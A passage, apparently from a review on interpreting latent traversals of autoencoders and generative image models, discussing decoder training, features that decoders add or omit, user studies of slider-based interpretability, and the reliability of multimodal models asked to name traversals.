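How much the decoder adds beyond what the latent vector encodes depends on its training. Khungurn, Seripanitkarn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality*, explain that a diffusion decoder recovers large structures when the noise is strong and details when it is weak. When the noise is weak during training, the decoder's input already contains almost the whole image, so the decoder has little need for the latent vector. The researchers trained three versions on small photographs, using a schedule that favours weak noise and varying what the decoder had to predict at each step.

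| Prediction | Structural similarity to the original | FID, first program | FID, second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noise | 0.50 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| The clean image | 0.91 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.82 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

FID measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones, and lower is better. It does not compare each picture with its original. In the second program's results, the version that predicts noise produced more realistic pictures than the version that predicts the clean image, but its reconstructions were much less accurate. Sharpness and realism are therefore poor guides to what the latent vector contains. To address this, Khungurn and colleagues begin training with pure noise as the decoder's only other input, which forces the decoder to rely on the vector.

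### Decoders trained after the encoder

If researchers train a decoder on the vectors of a frozen encoder, the decoder has no influence on what the vectors contain. It learns to draw the best picture it can from them. When training penalises squared error, the best picture for a vector z is the average of all the images with that vector:

x̂ = E[x | z]

Suppose the vector records a person's age but no separate information about their hair, and that age and greyness have a correlation of 0.8 in the decoder's training photographs. If the relationship is linear, moving one standard deviation along a perfect age direction makes the decoded hair 0.8 standard deviations greyer. Unlike in the earlier grey-hair example, choosing a better direction can't remove this side effect, because the decoder predicts greyness from age.

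With a diffusion decoder, resampling the noise can help reveal the problem. Age would stay the same between draws, while greyness would vary with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. But with a correlation of 0.99, the spread would be only 0.14 and easy to overlook.

A researcher can test more directly whether the vector records hair colour by changing the hair colour in a photograph, encoding both versions and checking whether the vectors differ. She can also train another decoder on photographs in which age and hair colour are unrelated. If the hair then stops changing along the age direction, the original decoder had supplied the change. Training the encoder and decoder together reduces the problem, because the encoder is then trained to record details that the decoder would otherwise have to fill in.

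### Features that the decoder cannot draw

The opposite error occurs when a vector contains a feature that never appears in the decoded picture. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), David Bau and colleagues compared generated scenes with the training photographs and found that some kinds of object, such as people, appeared far less often in the generated scenes. A traversal cannot show a change in an object that the generator does not draw.

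Decoded pictures are especially likely to lose small features. Blood vessels cover only about 4 per cent of the pixels in a retinal photograph, so a decoder can omit them with little effect on the average error. Julian and colleagues' early versions did not reproduce the vessels acceptably, so they gave vessel pixels 12.29 times the usual weight. They report that vessels then made up half of the pixel error, although the share would be only about a third if errors were equally large everywhere. The final version still lost the finest vessels, so these traversals cannot show a disease that affects only those vessels. The decoder for the cross-sectional scans also smoothed away their speckle.

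Researchers can guard against this by measuring the feature in real images and in their reconstructions before running a traversal. Donovan-Maiye and colleagues compared 14 features of shape and brightness in about 4,000 cells, using two-dimensional versions of their model. The generated cells had similar values to the real ones but varied less. When training put almost all the weight on the second term of the VAE loss, the model produced nearly the same cell every time. If the reconstructions do not preserve a feature, a traversal in which that feature stays the same cannot show whether the encoder recorded it.

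### Whether people understand what they see

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can learn what latent numbers mean. The researchers used two artificial datasets, the simple shapes of dSprites and curves that each combine a straight line with a wave. For each dataset, they compared three generators, each with five latent numbers. The first followed the rule that produced the data, so every number had a clear meaning, such as size or slope. The second was an ordinary autoencoder, whose numbers mix these properties. The third was a VAE, which partially separates them.

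In a guessing task, participants saw a picture and had to decide whether one of its latent numbers was low, medium or high. They could consult either traversals, with seven steps from each of five starting points, or groups of examples with low, medium and high values. In the other task, interactive reconstruction, participants moved sliders for all five numbers until their picture matched a target by 90 per cent. They could skip a target after 30 seconds. Ninety people took part online, 15 for each combination of dataset and task version, and each used all three generators.

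The guessing task did not clearly distinguish the generators. None of its differences was significant after correction for the study's 435 tests, and participants were about equally confident with each generator. When they had groups of example curves to help them, they did better with the ordinary autoencoder than with the clear generator, at 81 against 65 per cent correct. In separate interviews, three participants described matching pictures by eye without working out what the latent number meant. In interactive reconstruction, the generators ranked in the expected order by the share of targets that participants reached.

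| Generator | Shapes | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15% | 34% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% |
| Known rule | 75% | 83% |

The layout of a traversal also affected the answers. Participants struggled when a shape moved horizontally, along the row of images, but did almost perfectly when it moved vertically. Rotation was difficult because its lowest and highest values look the same.

Ross and colleagues then asked ten students to use the sliders on models of handwritten digits and to name the latent numbers if they could. When the ordinary autoencoder had five latent numbers, only about a fifth of the students, on average, could name a given one. The clearest model had learned partly from digit labels, and students agreed that one of its latent numbers controlled which digit appeared. They agreed less about some of the others, one of which they named "up", "Widthish", "paint white"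 and "rotate cw, change focus".

This is good evidence that people can feel confident about static strips without understanding them. It does not show that sliders alone make the difference, because the interactive task also gave constant feedback and let participants change several numbers together. Some participants reached targets by trial and error. The models had at most ten latent numbers, and Ross and colleagues expect that tens or hundreds of sliders could be overwhelming. *LatentGandr* (2026), a system that addresses part of this difficulty, uses a similar reconstruction task to compare sliders for the whole latent space with controls fitted separately to each neighbourhood of it.

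### Names from multimodal models

Researchers can also ask a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, to name a traversal. *Explaining latent representations of generative models with large multimodal models* (2024) tried this with GPT-4-vision and three other models. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *LatentExplainer*, used GPT-4o. They gave it decoded strips and asked for a one-sentence description of the change, or "No clear explanation" if there was no clear pattern. They collected n answers, r₁ to r_n, and computed a certainty score from the similarity of each pair:

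certainty = Σ sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j

If the score reaches a threshold, the system returns the answer most similar to the others. Otherwise it returns no explanation.

The certainty score measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, so it can be perfect even when the name is wrong. This would happen if a strip only adds glasses but the model answers every time that the person gets older. The prompt can also encourage a particular answer. For generators designed to separate properties, it states that two rows of images "show the same pattern of change despite other variations", although that is one of the things a traversal should test.

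*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on altered pictures of familiar subjects. The models had recognised the unaltered subjects perfectly, but they answered only 17 per cent of counting questions about the altered pictures correctly. About 76 per cent of their answers were the ones the researchers had predicted from the usual version. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the figures are out of date. A model describing a traversal could still make the same kind of error, and might name a change that usually accompanies the one in the picture.

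Newer results are better but uneven. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared a Qwen3.6 model with human annotators on pictures made by intervening inside an image generator. In four of five experiments, the model agreed with an annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. But one effect involving colour was 7.9 percentage points with the human labels and only 2.5, no longer significant, with the model's. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) tested 19 models on finding the object that matters most to people's descriptions of a scene. The models succeeded in 57 to 65 per cent of scenes, compared with 73 per cent agreement between groups of people.

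None of these figures is an error rate for naming traversals. Researchers could measure one by using a generator with known controls, such as Ross and colleagues' shapes, and mixing in strips whose images are in random order. They would then count the wrong names given to real strips and all names given to shuffled ones. To check a single name, they can give it to someone who has not seen the traversal and ask that person to put a new, shuffled strip in order.

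### Traversals as a source of hypotheses

Researchers who read traversals by eye can reply that the names are hypotheses, which measurement can then test. Jan and colleagues value their approach because it generates hypotheses quickly and with little prior knowledge. Julian and colleagues similarly argue that when eye research relies on traits experts have already defined, it repeatedly studies features known to matter. Their traversals and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a latent number, often linked heart disease to the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. Few studies have examined this link, and Julian and colleagues recommend further work with scanners that show the choroid more clearly.

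Traversals can also reveal unwanted influences. Julian and colleagues traced some associations to cataracts and to the colour of the background, which may reflect age or ancestry. Another example is Jan and colleagues' latent number for a colony's horizontal position in the picture, which is unrelated to the colony's development. Researchers can notice such problems even if they can name a latent number only roughly.

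This defence is sound as long as someone makes the measurement on images that did not suggest the hypothesis. Jan and colleagues had already measured the radius of the bright central region by hand in 43 gastruloids, for a separate check on how consistently the colonies grew. Measuring new colonies the same way would show whether latent number 6 follows the region's size, and measuring the decoded images would show whether the decoder changes that size. They could also fit a PLS probe to the measured sizes and compare its direction with the axis of number 6.
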